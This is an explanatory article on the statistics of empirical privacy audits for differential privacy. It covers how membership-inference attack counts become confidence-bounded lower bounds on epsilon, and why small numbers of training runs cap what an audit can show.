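# Statistical confidence in empirical privacy audits: what a small number of attack repetitions can and cannot show about differential privacy

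## What a privacy audit measures

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a computation can reveal about any one person in the data. An algorithm that meets this limit adds random noise so that its output looks much the same whether or not the data includes a given record. The US Census Bureau has used differential privacy for published tables, and Google has used it for a language model. A parameter called epsilon sets how strict the limit is, and its value is derived mathematically from a description of the algorithm. A privacy audit tests epsilon by experiment. The auditor runs the algorithm many times, sometimes with a chosen record in the data and sometimes without, and tries to tell from the output alone whether the record was included. The auditor then uses the success rate to calculate a lower bound on epsilon.

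### The guarantee

Two datasets are neighbours if one of them contains exactly one record more than the other. A randomised algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy (DP) if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′, in either order, and for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The data are fixed, so the probabilities come only from the algorithm's random choices. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. If both were zero, the output could not depend on the data at all and would be useless.

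Delta is a small additive allowance in the inequality. An algorithm that publishes the entire dataset with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the inequality with ε = 0, so practitioners keep δ tiny. A common shorthand, used in the survey *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025), wrongly describes δ as the probability that the ε guarantee fails to hold. As *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) points out, an algorithm can satisfy (ε, δ)-DP without satisfying the stricter (ε, 0)-DP with probability 1 − δ.

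What a given epsilon permits is easiest to see from the attacker's side. In a membership inference attack, somebody looks at the output and guesses whether a particular record was in the data. The true positive rate (TPR) is how often the attacker guesses "present" when the record was there; the false positive rate (FPR) is how often the attacker guesses "present" when it was not. For δ = 0, Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, give the highest possible TPR as the smaller of e^ε × FPR and 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − FPR). Kazan and colleagues express the limit as a change of belief. Take an attacker who knows every other record and thinks the target is present with probability p. After seeing the output, that attacker's probability can be at most p / (p + (1 − p) × e^(−ε)). Putting numbers into both formulas gives:

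| Limit on the attacker | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest TPR at an FPR of 1% | 2.7% | 99.97% |
| Highest TPR at an FPR of 0.01% | 0.027% | 30% |
| Highest final belief, starting from 50% | 73% | 99.97% |
| Highest final belief, starting from 1% | 2.7% | 97% |

At ε = 1 the attacker learns something, but not much. At ε = 8 the guarantee hardly restricts an attacker who can tolerate one false alarm in a hundred, and it becomes a real limit only when false alarms must be very rare. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practitioners' guide, still classes ε ≤ 1 as strong and anything up to 10 as reasonable for many applications. From the table alone, that second tier looks generous. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) describe the usual defence in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, which is that the mathematical analysis is pessimistic and real algorithms leak less than their ε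 allows. They call this plausible but far from certain, and an audit is one way to investigate it.

A single (ε, δ) pair can also understate an algorithm's privacy. The Census Bureau reported ε = 19.61 at δ = 10^(−10) for its 2020 redistricting data, and that pair by itself allows a TPR close to 100% at an FPR of 1%. Terada and colleagues analyzed the more detailed guarantee from which the Bureau had derived the pair. At an FPR of 1%, that guarantee restricts an attacker as tightly as ε = 4.25 with δ = 0.

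### Private training

Most published audits in machine learning concern DP-SGD, the private version of stochastic gradient descent. At each step, ordinary training takes a batch of examples, computes a gradient for each one (the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters to fit that example better), averages the gradients, and moves the parameters slightly in that direction. DP-SGD makes two changes, which *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) established for neural networks. It first clips each example's gradient, scaling it down if its length exceeds a fixed norm C, to limit how much any single record can affect the model. It then adds Gaussian noise in proportion to C to mask the remaining influence. A separate calculation, the privacy accountant, adds up the privacy loss from all the steps and yields an epsilon for the whole training run.

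*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^(−10) for a Google language model with one billion parameters, trained for 100,000 steps of DP-SGD. A "record" here is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (word fragments), not a person or a document. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record. For seven records together, the general rule multiplies epsilon by seven, to 14. An auditor therefore has to check what counts as one record in each guarantee before comparing their epsilons.

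### A multi-run audit, step by step

*Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) sets out the basic protocol for auditing the privacy of a trained model.

1. The auditor fixes a dataset D₀ and picks a canary, a test record to insert or leave out. Adding the canary to D₀ gives its neighbour D₁. The canary need not resemble real data. The guarantee covers every possible record, so an auditor is free to pick a strange one that should leave a strong trace.
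2. The auditor trains n₀ models on D₀ and n₁ models on D₁, with fresh randomness every time.
3. Each model gets a score, a single number that ought to be higher if the canary was in the training data. A simple choice is the model's loss on the canary with the sign reversed, because models tend to fit the records they trained on. An auditor who can see the intermediate steps of training can build a sharper score from them.
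4. The auditor compares each score with a threshold and guesses "present" if the score reaches it, "absent" if it does not.
5. The auditor counts the errors: false positives among the n₀ models that never saw the canary, and false negatives among the n₁ models that did.

A repetition, or run, consists of training a model once and attacking it once. The runs must be independent because every later statistical step treats the error counts like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses.

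The step from error rates to epsilon needs only the definition. Let S be the set of all models for which the auditor would guess "present". The probability of landing in S is the TPR when the canary was in the data and the FPR when it was not. D₀ and D₁ are neighbours, so the inequality applies to S:

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, and therefore ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026), an audit of DP software libraries, describes auditing as this same inversion. DP limits the attacker's success, so observed success gives a lower bound on epsilon. Suppose an attack has a TPR of 30% and an FPR of 2%, with δ negligible. The ratio of TPR to FPR is 15, and its natural logarithm, 2.7, is the lower bound on epsilon. An algorithm with ε = 2 could not produce these rates, because at an FPR of 2% the TPR would be below 15%.

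The inequality holds for every set of outputs, so it also holds for the models outside S, those for which the auditor guesses "absent". That gives a companion bound from the true negative rate (TNR, or 1 − FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR, or 1 − TPR):

ε ≥ ln((TNR − δ) / FNR).

Jagielski and colleagues work through a case with a TPR of 0.8, an FPR of 0.4 and no delta. The bound from the "present" guesses is ln(0.8/0.4) = ln 2, about 0.69. The companion bound, from the "absent" guesses, is ln(0.6/0.2) = ln 3, about 1.10. Both bounds hold for the same epsilon, so the auditor keeps the larger one, which requires no extra runs. The companion bound is larger whenever TPR and FPR add up to more than one, as happens when a low threshold makes the auditor guess "present" most of the time.

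These formulas use the attack's true error rates, but the auditor has only counts. If the attack produces no false positives, the formula divides by zero and gives an infinite epsilon, which a few hundred runs cannot justify. Auditors therefore replace each observed error rate with an upper confidence bound, usually Clopper-Pearson, before taking the logarithm.

### Three different epsilons

Papers and audit reports often write plain "epsilon" for three different things.

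The true epsilon is the smallest value for which the inequality holds, at the chosen δ, for the algorithm as it actually runs. The inequality must hold for all neighbouring datasets and all sets of outputs, including ones that no auditor will try. The true epsilon is usually unknown. The proved epsilon is an upper bound on it, which an analyst derives from the algorithm's description, and it holds only if the code matches that description. The audited lower bound comes from the attack and holds at a stated confidence level. When both bounds hold, the true epsilon lies between them.

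In one experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, on a small neural network that sorts shoppers into groups by their purchases, the proved epsilon was 4 and the audited lower bound was 0.46, so the true value could lie anywhere between them. An older attack on the same setup had yielded a lower bound of only 0.04. The algorithm was the same in both audits, so the audited figure arguably measures the attack about as much as it measures the algorithm. The proved figure can also change while the true epsilon stays the same. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) recounts how the accounting method introduced in 2016 brought the proved epsilon of DP-SGD below 10 for the same algorithm, and how later papers tightened the analysis further.

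An audited lower bound above the proved epsilon may indicate a bug in the code or a mistake in the proof. The audit may also be one of the few that come out too high by chance, or the auditor and the proof may define neighbouring datasets differently. Some proofs define neighbours by replacing a record instead of adding or removing one. A replacement amounts to one removal plus one addition, so its epsilon can be up to twice as large. An auditor who replaces records but checks the result against an add-or-remove guarantee could therefore wrongly conclude that a sound algorithm violates its guarantee.

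### What the confidence level refers to

Suppose an audit reports a lower bound of 1.2 on epsilon at 95% confidence. This means that if the auditor repeated the entire audit many times with fresh runs, at least 95% of the resulting lower bounds would be at or below the true epsilon. In the definition that Dorseuil and colleagues use, the true epsilon is a fixed, unknown number, and the bound varies from one audit to the next. The 95% is therefore not the probability that this particular bound of 1.2 is correct. Jagielski and colleagues likewise stress that their 99% refers only to the randomness of the sampled runs.

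An audit's confidence level applies to the statement "epsilon is at least this large". It is not the probability that the algorithm is private. A procedure that ignored its data and always returned zero would give a valid lower bound at any confidence level, because epsilon is never negative, but its output would be useless. The two are easy to confuse. Annamalai and colleagues, for example, write that if an auditor fails to refute the guarantee, clients "can be assured that the implementation satisfies the DP guarantees" at a level such as 95% or 99.999%. A failed attack does not support that conclusion, however often the auditor repeats it, because it does not put an upper bound on epsilon.

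### Why people audit, and where the method came from

The most practical reason to run a privacy audit is to catch bugs. A program that adds too little noise does not crash, and the model it trains may look more accurate. Dorseuil and colleagues list incorrect noise calibration and faulty sampling of training batches among the errors that have broken claimed guarantees. The sparse vector technique is a well-known method for reporting which of many queries exceed a threshold. According to Annamalai and colleagues, manual checks showed that most implementations of it were not differentially private at all.

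Researchers also audit to learn whether a proof is loose. If the audit's lower bound is close to the proved epsilon, a better proof could lower that epsilon only slightly. A regulator or a data protection agreement may require a particular epsilon, and an audit can then reveal that the actual guarantee is weaker, whether through carelessness or intent. Official guidance for such checks is recent. NIST, the US standards agency, issued the final version of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, by Near, Darais and colleagues, in March 2025.

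Annamalai and colleagues trace research on auditing back to 2013. *Detecting Violations of Differential Privacy* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2018) presented an influential early auditing tool. The tool runs an algorithm on two neighbouring inputs, counts how often the output falls into a chosen set, and tests whether the two counts are compatible with a given epsilon. One published variant of the sparse vector technique was set to ε = 0.2 but actually had an epsilon of 0.35, and the tool could rule out values up to about 0.3. A test like this took 500,000 runs on each input, but the algorithms were so small that every test finished within 23 seconds.

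Jagielski and colleagues brought the approach to DP-SGD two years later. Each run now meant training a model, and they used only 500 runs on each side, plus as many again to choose the threshold. They designed a canary whose effect would survive clipping, inserted up to eight copies of it, and divided the resulting bound by the number of copies. They did not think experiments could settle how private an algorithm is, since nobody can anticipate all future attacks, and they compared their work to cryptanalysis, in which people learn about a cipher by trying to break it. Their models were logistic regressions and two-layer networks with at most 10,000 training records, whereas a single training run of VaultGemma used 2,048 chips. Repeating a run of that size a thousand times for an audit is impractical, and some newer methods train only once, with many canaries in the data.

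## Turning attack results into a lower bound on epsilon

Putting the observed TPR and FPR straight into ln((TPR − δ) / FPR) can give a very misleading estimate of epsilon, as Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) show in *Debugging Differential Privacy*. Suppose the auditor makes N runs on each dataset and the attack guesses "present" only once, correctly. The observed TPR is 1/N and the observed FPR is zero, so the estimated epsilon is infinite as long as 1/N is larger than δ. If the auditor then makes one more run on each dataset and the attack gets both wrong, both observed rates become 1/(N + 1) and the estimate falls to zero.

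Infinite estimates occur in real audits. In *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators*, Fatima, Limnios and colleagues (2026) tested programs that release a distorted copy of a social network to hide whether any particular connection was in the original. One attack used only the part of the network around the target connection. Against a program with an epsilon of 1, it gave an infinite estimate for at least one of the 30 connections tested, based on 2,000 outputs generated with the connection and 2,000 without it. Once they allowed for chance, the lower bound was 0 for all 30.

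An attack with an FPR of 2% has a 13% chance of producing no false positives in 100 runs, so observing none does not show that the FPR is zero. The auditor therefore needs the highest FPR that could plausibly have produced so few false positives, and the lowest TPR that could plausibly have produced so many true positives.

### The standard procedure

Jagielski and colleagues set out the procedure for δ = 0, and *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula that includes δ. More recently, Aketi, Ullah and Gade (2026), in *Canaries in the Bank*, applied it at Meta to a method for generating synthetic text.

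1. Before looking at any results, the auditor fixes the canary, the threshold, δ, the number of runs on each dataset (n₁ with the canary, n₀ without) and the confidence level, written 1 − α. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05.
2. The auditor makes the runs and counts the true positives, x₁, and the false positives, x₀.
3. The auditor splits the error probability α in half, and uses one half for a lower bound on the TPR and the other for an upper bound on the FPR:

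   TPR_L = Beta⁻¹(α/2; x₁, n₁ − x₁ + 1)

   FPR_U = Beta⁻¹(1 − α/2; x₀ + 1, n₀ − x₀)

   If there are no true positives, TPR_L is 0. If every run without the canary gives a false positive, FPR_U is 1.
4. The audited lower bound is the largest of three numbers:

   0, ln((TPR_L − δ) / FPR_U) and ln((1 − FPR_U − δ) / (1 − TPR_L)).

   The auditor ignores a logarithm if its numerator is zero or negative.

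Beta⁻¹(q; a, b) is the q-quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters a and b, which any statistics package provides. The two formulas in step 3 are the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bounds. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) defines the upper bound as the smallest rate at which the probability of a count at or below the observed one is at most α/2.

If an attack produces 2 false positives in 100 runs, FPR_U at 95% confidence is 7.04%. At that true rate, two or fewer false positives would occur in only 2.5% of audits, and at any higher rate such a low count would be rarer. The lower bound on the TPR works the same way. If the attack detects the canary in 40 of 100 runs, TPR_L is 30.3%, because at that true rate 40 or more detections would occur in 2.5% of audits. Auditors use the Beta distribution only because its tail probabilities equal those of the binomial, which lets them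 compute the bounds directly instead of searching by trial and error.

Auditors mostly choose the Clopper-Pearson interval over alternatives such as the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals because it is exact. As Dorseuil and colleagues explain, it uses the binomial distribution itself rather than a normal approximation. A normal approximation is least accurate for very small counts, and the number of false positives in an audit is usually small.

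For an auditor who inserts k identical copies of the canary, dividing the bound by k is right only when δ = 0. With δ above zero, Jagielski and colleagues solve an equation numerically instead. In the notation used here, the auditor looks for the largest x that satisfies

FPR_U × x^(k+1) − (FPR_U − δ) × x^k − TPR_L × x + (TPR_L − δ) = 0,

and reports ln x. For a single copy, this gives the first logarithm in step 4 again.

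### Why the bound holds

The proof has one part about counting and one about privacy. Jagielski and colleagues give it for δ = 0 as their Theorem 2.

The true FPR, p, is unknown. FPR_U falls below p only when the auditor sees a false-positive count so low that a count of that size or smaller has probability below α/2 when the rate is p. The probability that FPR_U is wrong is therefore below α/2, and the same argument covers TPR_L. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of the two bounds is wrong is at most α/2 + α/2 = α, however the two failures are related.

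In the remaining audits, at least 1 − α of the total, both bounds are right. For those the definition of differential privacy gives

e^ε ≥ (TPR − δ) / FPR ≥ (TPR_L − δ) / FPR_U.

The first inequality is the definition rearranged. The second holds because the auditor has replaced the numerator with a value no larger and the denominator with a value no smaller. Taking logarithms gives the bound. The argument does not depend on how the algorithm works or how good the attack is, so a poor attack gives a low but valid bound. Readers who implement the procedure from Jagielski and colleagues' paper should follow the pseudocode, because the running text swaps the upper and lower bounds.

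The second logarithm in step 4, the companion bound from the "absent" guesses, can be included without lowering the confidence level. Its lower bound on the TNR is 1 − FPR_U and its upper bound on the FNR is 1 − TPR_L, so both logarithms are valid whenever the original two bounds are right. Aketi and colleagues bounded the four rates separately and gave each bound a quarter of the error probability, which was more cautious than necessary. This made almost no difference with their million trials on each dataset, but in an audit with 100 runs per dataset and the counts above (40 and 2), it would lower the bound on epsilon from 1.46 to 1.31.

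Auditors can check the procedure on an algorithm whose true epsilon is known. Fatima and colleagues audited randomised response, which flips each possible connection in a network with a fixed probability that determines epsilon. They set epsilon to 1 and ran 30 audits at 95% confidence on the friendship network of a karate club, each with a different target connection. The bounds averaged 0.93, and the largest was 1.01, slightly above the true value. At 95% confidence, up to 1.5 of 30 bounds may exceed the true epsilon on average, so the largest of the 30 is not itself a 95% bound.

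### The same success rate at four sample sizes

Suppose four auditors attack the same algorithm with different numbers of runs, and all observe a TPR of 40% and an FPR of 2%. Each has a point estimate of ln(0.40/0.02) = ln 20 = 3.00. At 95% confidence and δ = 0, their lower bounds are very different:

| Runs per dataset | True positives | False positives | TPR_L | FPR_U | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
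| 50 | 20 | 1 | 26.4% | 10.65% | 0.91 |
| 100 | 40 | 2 | 30.3% | 7.04% | 1.46 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 20 | 36.9% | 3.07% | 2.49 |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 200 | 39.0% | 2.29% | 2.83 |

If the proved epsilon were 2, the auditor with 1,000 runs could report a violation but the auditor with 100 runs could not, even though their attacks did equally well.

Most of the loss comes from the false positives. At 100 runs the bound is 1.54 below the point estimate, and the uncertainty about the FPR accounts for 1.26 of that. The logarithm depends on relative error, and a count of 2 leaves a large relative error. A single run can therefore shift the result noticeably. With 40 true positives in 100 runs, here is what different numbers of false positives would give:

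| False positives in 100 runs | Point estimate | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 2.13 |
| 1 | 3.69 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 2.59 | 1.27 |

The procedure returns a finite lower bound on epsilon even when an attack produces no false positives. The bound is 0 for the attack that guessed "present" only once, and for an attack that never errs it depends on the number of runs.

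More runs tighten the lower bound, but with diminishing returns. Pillutla, McMahan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unleashing the Power of Randomization in Auditing Differentially Private ML* that the width of standard confidence intervals for a proportion shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of runs. The example follows this closely once the counts are large. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 runs reduces the gap between the lower bound and the point estimate from 0.51 to 0.16, a factor of about √10. Halving the gap takes roughly four times as many trained models.

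When the counts are large, raising the confidence level lowers the bound relatively little. Tramèr and colleagues audited a published training method for a classifier of handwritten digits, with a claimed epsilon of 0.21 at δ = 10^(−5). They trained 100,000 models on each dataset and counted 4,922 true positives and 174 false positives, for a point estimate of 3.34. At 95% confidence, these counts give a lower bound of about 3.17. The team chose an error probability of only 10^(−10). This put the TPR above 4.491% and the FPR below 0.274%, which still gave a lower bound of 2.79. The code turned out to add too little noise, by a factor equal to the batch size.

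Subtracting δ has no visible effect on that calculation because δ is thousands of times smaller than the TPR. This is typical of audits that train models. Lu, Munoz and colleagues (2022), in *A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, estimate that the smallest probabilities they can measure with confidence are around 0.01, whereas δ would be below 0.001 even for a dataset of 1,000 records. The formula should still include the subtraction, because without it the auditor tests a stricter guarantee, with δ = 0, which the algorithm's designers may never have claimed.

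### When the counts are binomial

Clopper-Pearson bounds are exact for binomial counts. A count is binomial if it is the number of successes in a fixed number of independent trials with the same success probability. An audit has to be designed to produce such counts.

The auditor has to choose the threshold without looking at the scores used in the final counts, because picking the most favourable threshold afterwards pushes the bound up. Tramèr and colleagues chose theirs on a separate batch of models, which they then discarded. The auditor also has to fix the number of runs in advance. Recalculating the bound after every ten runs and stopping once it exceeds the claimed epsilon makes the auditor more likely to report a violation that is due to chance.

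Independence is easier to break by accident. Suppose the training script resets the random number generator to the same seed at the start of each run. All 100 models trained on a dataset are then identical, and the attack produces the same result 100 times. Suppose also that the algorithm reveals nothing, so its epsilon is 0, and that half of all models exceed the attack's threshold. With probability one quarter, the model trained with the canary exceeds the threshold and the model trained without it does not. The auditor then counts 100 true positives and no false positives, and calculates a lower bound of 3.28 on epsilon. Less extreme versions are harder to notice, such as a script that cycles through ten seeds and so produces only ten different models per dataset in 100 runs.

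Some kinds of shared randomness are acceptable. An auditor may use the same seed for the i-th run with the canary and the i-th run without it. The runs on each dataset are still independent, so each count is still binomial, and the union bound does not require the two counts to be independent of each other. The auditor may also start every run from the same initial weights, as Jagielski and colleagues did in some experiments. The proofs for DP-SGD hold for any fixed starting point, so this is a valid test of the proved epsilon. However, the resulting lower bound applies to training from that starting point, and training from random weights may leak less.

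An auditor with several canaries can save money by testing all of them against one set of canary-free models, and each canary's own bound remains valid. However, the auditor cannot validly add up the false positives for different canaries as if each had come from a new model. If the auditor intends to report the best of several canaries, the error probability has to cover all of them. Aketi and colleagues tested five canaries per attack at an overall error probability of 5%, and allowed each canary 1%.

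Scores from canaries in the same model are not independent, because they share all the randomness of that model's training and so tend to rise and fall together. Suppose an auditor trains 20 models with 50 canaries in each, and the outcomes for any two canaries in the same model have a correlation of just 0.1. The 1,000 outcomes then give an estimate of the average success rate that is only about as precise as one from 170 independent outcomes. Clopper-Pearson with n = 1,000 would therefore give a lower bound that is too high more often than its stated confidence level allows. In practice the correlation is unknown, and Pillutla and colleagues criticise earlier audits for assuming independence without a rigorous justification. Those audits also ignored that inserting many canaries at once makes the datasets differ by many records. Valid methods for many canaries per model exist, but they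 use a different calculation from the binomial one.

### Bounding the ratio directly

The Clopper-Pearson bound is looser than necessary because it accounts for sampling error in the TPR and FPR separately. With true rates of 40% and 2% and 100 runs per dataset, the bound would exceed the true value of ln 20 only if the attack had no false positives and detected the canary in at least 82 runs, when the expected number is 40. This practically never happens, so the real confidence is far above the nominal 95%. Some auditors therefore use other intervals, including Bayesian ones, which depend on a prior distribution for the error rates.

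Lu and colleagues call the separate bounds "highly suboptimal" and use the log-Katz interval instead, a method from medical statistics for comparing the risk in two groups. It treats the logarithm of the ratio as a single quantity with a single standard error. For n runs on each dataset, the lower end is

ln(x₁ / x₀) − z × √(1/x₁ + 1/x₀ − 2/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. In their simulations this interval contained the true ratio about as often as it should, while Clopper-Pearson was much too cautious.

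For the example with rates of 40% and 2%, the two methods compare as follows:

| Runs per dataset | Clopper-Pearson | Log-Katz |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.91 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 1.46 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.49 | 2.56 |
| 10,000 | 2.83 | 2.86 |

An auditor who needs only a lower bound could use z = 1.645 instead of 1.96, because 1.96 also covers the upper end of the interval, which audits don't report. With 100 runs, the log-Katz bound would then be 1.83.

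Log-Katz has the largest advantage over Clopper-Pearson when there are few runs, which is also when it is least reliable. It depends on a normal approximation to the logarithm of a count, and 1 or 2 false positives are too few for that. With no false positives the formula fails, because both the ratio and its standard error become infinite. At a true FPR of 2% this would happen in 36% of audits with 50 runs per dataset and in 13% of those with 100. An auditor who reported an infinite lower bound in these cases would be wrong in far more than 5% of audits. By 1,000 runs the approximation is much better, but the advantage has shrunk to 0.07. Log-Katz also requires the two counts to be independent, so unlike Clopper-Pearson it doesn't allow the two datasets to share seeds.

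Nasr and colleagues also write that it is not clear whether the log-Katz interval is valid when δ is above zero, because log-Katz bounds the ratio TPR / FPR and the guarantee then concerns (TPR − δ) / FPR. Lu and colleagues set δ to 0 in all their experiments, including those on DP-SGD, whose guarantee has a positive δ. They do sketch a remedy, which is to split the expression into TPR / FPR minus δ / FPR. An auditor can then bound the first part with log-Katz and the second with an ordinary lower bound on the FPR, provided that the error probability covers both.

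In the 100-run example with δ = 10^(−5), the lower bound on the FPR is 0.24%, so the second part is at most 0.004. Subtracting it from a ratio of 4.97 changes the bound on epsilon from 1.603 to 1.602. Omitting δ therefore leaves a gap in the justification but causes little error as long as the TPR is far above δ. For an attack that succeeds only on very rare outputs, with a TPR close to δ, omitting δ could make the audit report a violation where there is none.

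## How many repetitions a given epsilon requires

A perfect attack detects the canary in every run that includes it and never reports it in a run that does not. Even this result gives only a finite lower bound on epsilon, the repetition ceiling. This ceiling depends on the number of runs, the confidence level and δ, so an auditor can calculate it before training any models.

### Calculating the ceiling

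Suppose the auditor makes n runs on each dataset and allows a total error probability of α. If the attack makes no mistakes, the auditor can calculate the two Clopper-Pearson limits by hand.

1. The lower bound on the TPR is the rate p at which n detections in n runs have probability α/2. This means p^n = α/2, so p = (α/2)^(1/n). Call this value q.
2. The upper bound on the FPR is the rate p at which n runs without a false positive have probability α/2. This means (1 − p)^n = α/2, so p = 1 − q.
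3. With these two limits, the lower bound on epsilon is

   ln((q − δ) / (1 − q)).

The companion bound from the "absent" guesses has the same value. For large n, q is close to 1 and 1 − q is close to ln(2/α)/n, so the ceiling is roughly

ln(n / ln(2/α)).

At 95% confidence, ln(2/α) is ln 40, or 3.69. For 100 runs, the approximation gives 3.30 and the exact ceiling is 3.28. For 10 runs, the approximation gives 1.00 and the exact ceiling is 0.81, so small audits need the exact formula. δ has a negligible effect here because q is far larger than any sensible δ.

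Jagielski and colleagues calculated the ceiling for their own audits, which used 500 runs on each dataset at 99% confidence. Here q = 0.005^(1/500) = 0.98946 and 1 − q = 0.01054, so their ratio is 93.9 and its logarithm is 4.54. When they removed the noise from DP-SGD and started every model from the same weights, the true epsilon was infinite and the attack made no errors, but the audit returned 4.54 at each of the three clipping norms they tried. A reader who saw only these results might well mistake 4.54 for a property of the algorithm.

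With eight copies of the canary, the division by eight lowers the ceiling for 500 runs from 4.54 to 0.57. Extra copies are worthwhile only if they strengthen the attack enough to outweigh this reduction.

The table gives the ceiling for δ = 0:

| Runs per dataset | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 20 | 1.60 | 1.19 | 0.77 |
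| 100 | 3.28 | 2.91 | 2.54 |
| 500 | 4.91 | 4.54 | 4.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.60 | 5.24 | 4.88 |
| 10,000 | 7.90 | 7.54 | 7.18 |
| 100,000 | 10.21 | 9.85 | 9.48 |

The number of trained models is twice the number in the first column. Papers do not always make clear whether "trials" means the total number of models or the number trained on each dataset. *Adversary Instantiation* gives a limit of 5.60 for 1,000 trials, which is the 95% value for 1,000 runs on each dataset. If the 1,000 were the total, the limit would be 4.91.

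Solving the formula for n gives the smallest audit that could possibly demonstrate a given epsilon. For δ = 0,

n = ln(2/α) / ln(1 + e^(−ε)),

rounded up. At 95% confidence, an epsilon of 1 takes at least 12 runs per dataset, 2 takes 30, and 4 takes 204. An epsilon of 8 takes about 11,000 and an epsilon of 10 about 81,000, or 162,000 trained models. Even the 30 runs for an epsilon of 2 would mean training a model like VaultGemma sixty times.

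Published audits run into this limit. Dorseuil and colleagues reproduced an earlier audit of a small network trained on housing data, with proved epsilons of 1, 4, 8, 12 and 24. Each audit consisted of 5,000 runs, and each run included the canary with probability one half. With about 2,500 runs per dataset, the standard bound cannot exceed 6.52 at 95% confidence, so no attack could have brought it up to the proved value for the three largest epsilons. To reach those values, an auditor has to assume something about the algorithm. Each run took only 250 training steps, but repeating every audit with 16 seeds brought the total to 400,000 runs.

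### Why the ceiling rises so slowly

To establish a large lower bound on epsilon, an auditor must show that the attack's error rate is very small. If the attack detects the canary almost every time, a lower bound of 8 means that its FPR is below e^(−8), or about 1 in 3,000. Suppose the FPR were 1 in 1,000. The auditor would have a 90% chance of seeing no false positives in 100 runs, and a 37% chance of seeing none in 1,000. Seeing none in either case would therefore be weak evidence that the rate is 1 in 3,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. To rule out every rate above 1 in 3,000 with the required confidence, the auditor needs 3.69 × 3,000 runs without a false positive, or about 11,000.

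Ten times as many runs reduce the highest plausible FPR by a factor of ten, which raises the ceiling on the epsilon an audit can demonstrate by ln 10, or about 2.30. Each additional unit of epsilon requires e, or about 2.72, times as many runs, so the number of runs grows exponentially with the epsilon to be demonstrated.

The ceiling is partly due to the standard procedure, which bounds the TPR and the FPR separately. An auditor could instead count the correct guesses over both datasets together. If δ = 0 and an algorithm satisfies a given ε, the probability that all 2n guesses are correct is at most (e^ε / (1 + e^ε))^(2n). Setting this equal to α gives a ceiling of 4.19 for 100 runs per dataset at 95% confidence, compared with 3.28 from the standard procedure. The difference approaches about 0.90 as n grows. No valid method can have a higher ceiling, because one that reported a higher bound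 after a perfect result would be wrong with probability greater than α for some algorithm. Even this ceiling grows only with the logarithm of n.

The number of guesses also limits how large an epsilon an audit with a single training run can reject. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) describes an audit that used the method of *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023), with 200 canary users, each included at random, and 100 guesses about which of them were in the data. As a sanity check, the audit was also run on a broken version of the algorithm that added no noise. All 100 guesses were correct, but the audit still could not reject a claimed epsilon of 4. That claim allows each guess to be correct with probability up to 0.982, so the probability of 100 correct guesses could be as high as 0.982^100, or about 16%. The paper reports a p-value of 0.168, which includes a small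 allowance for δ. Bringing the p-value below 5% would have taken 166 correct guesses out of 166. An auditor can calculate beforehand, without any training runs, whether a completely broken algorithm would fail the audit.

### What a higher confidence level costs

The approximation is ln n − ln(ln(2/α)). The error probability α enters through a logarithm of a logarithm, so it has little influence in large audits. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% lowers the ceiling by 0.36, whether the auditor makes 1,000 runs or 100,000. Keeping the ceiling the same would take 44% more runs, or about twice as many if confidence rises from 95% to 99.9%. The loss is proportionally much greater in very small audits. With 10 runs, raising confidence from 95% to 99% cuts the ceiling from 0.81 to 0.36.

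Dividing the error probability carelessly has a similar effect. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) recommends one-sided confidence intervals because the lower bound on epsilon uses only one end of each interval. The α/2 in the ceiling formula is already one-sided. An auditor who means to allow 2.5% for each rate, but asks a statistics package for two-sided 97.5% intervals, gets only 1.25% at the end the bound uses. This lowers the ceiling by about 0.17 and wastes about a sixth of the runs.

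### When a positive estimate becomes zero

When an attack makes errors, as most do, the size of the counts matters as well as the number of runs. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, by Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), covers every possible pair of counts for 200, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 runs per dataset. They compared the raw estimate, which puts the observed rates into the formula, with the Clopper-Pearson bound at 95% confidence. They left out pairs whose raw estimate was zero or infinite.

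The largest finite raw estimate comes from an attack that detects the canary every time and makes one false positive. It equals ln((1 − δ) × n), which is 6.9 for 1,000 runs and 9.2 for 10,000, so even without correction it grows only logarithmically with n. At 10,000 runs, the correction reduces it from 9.2 to 7.49.

The other finding, which is more troublesome in practice, is that more runs did not lower the largest raw estimate that fell to zero after correction. It stayed at about 2.4, even though a smaller share of the raw estimates fell to zero and the average gap between raw and corrected estimates shrank. An auditor with 10,000 runs per dataset can therefore observe a raw epsilon of 2.4 and have no evidence at the 95% level that epsilon is above zero.

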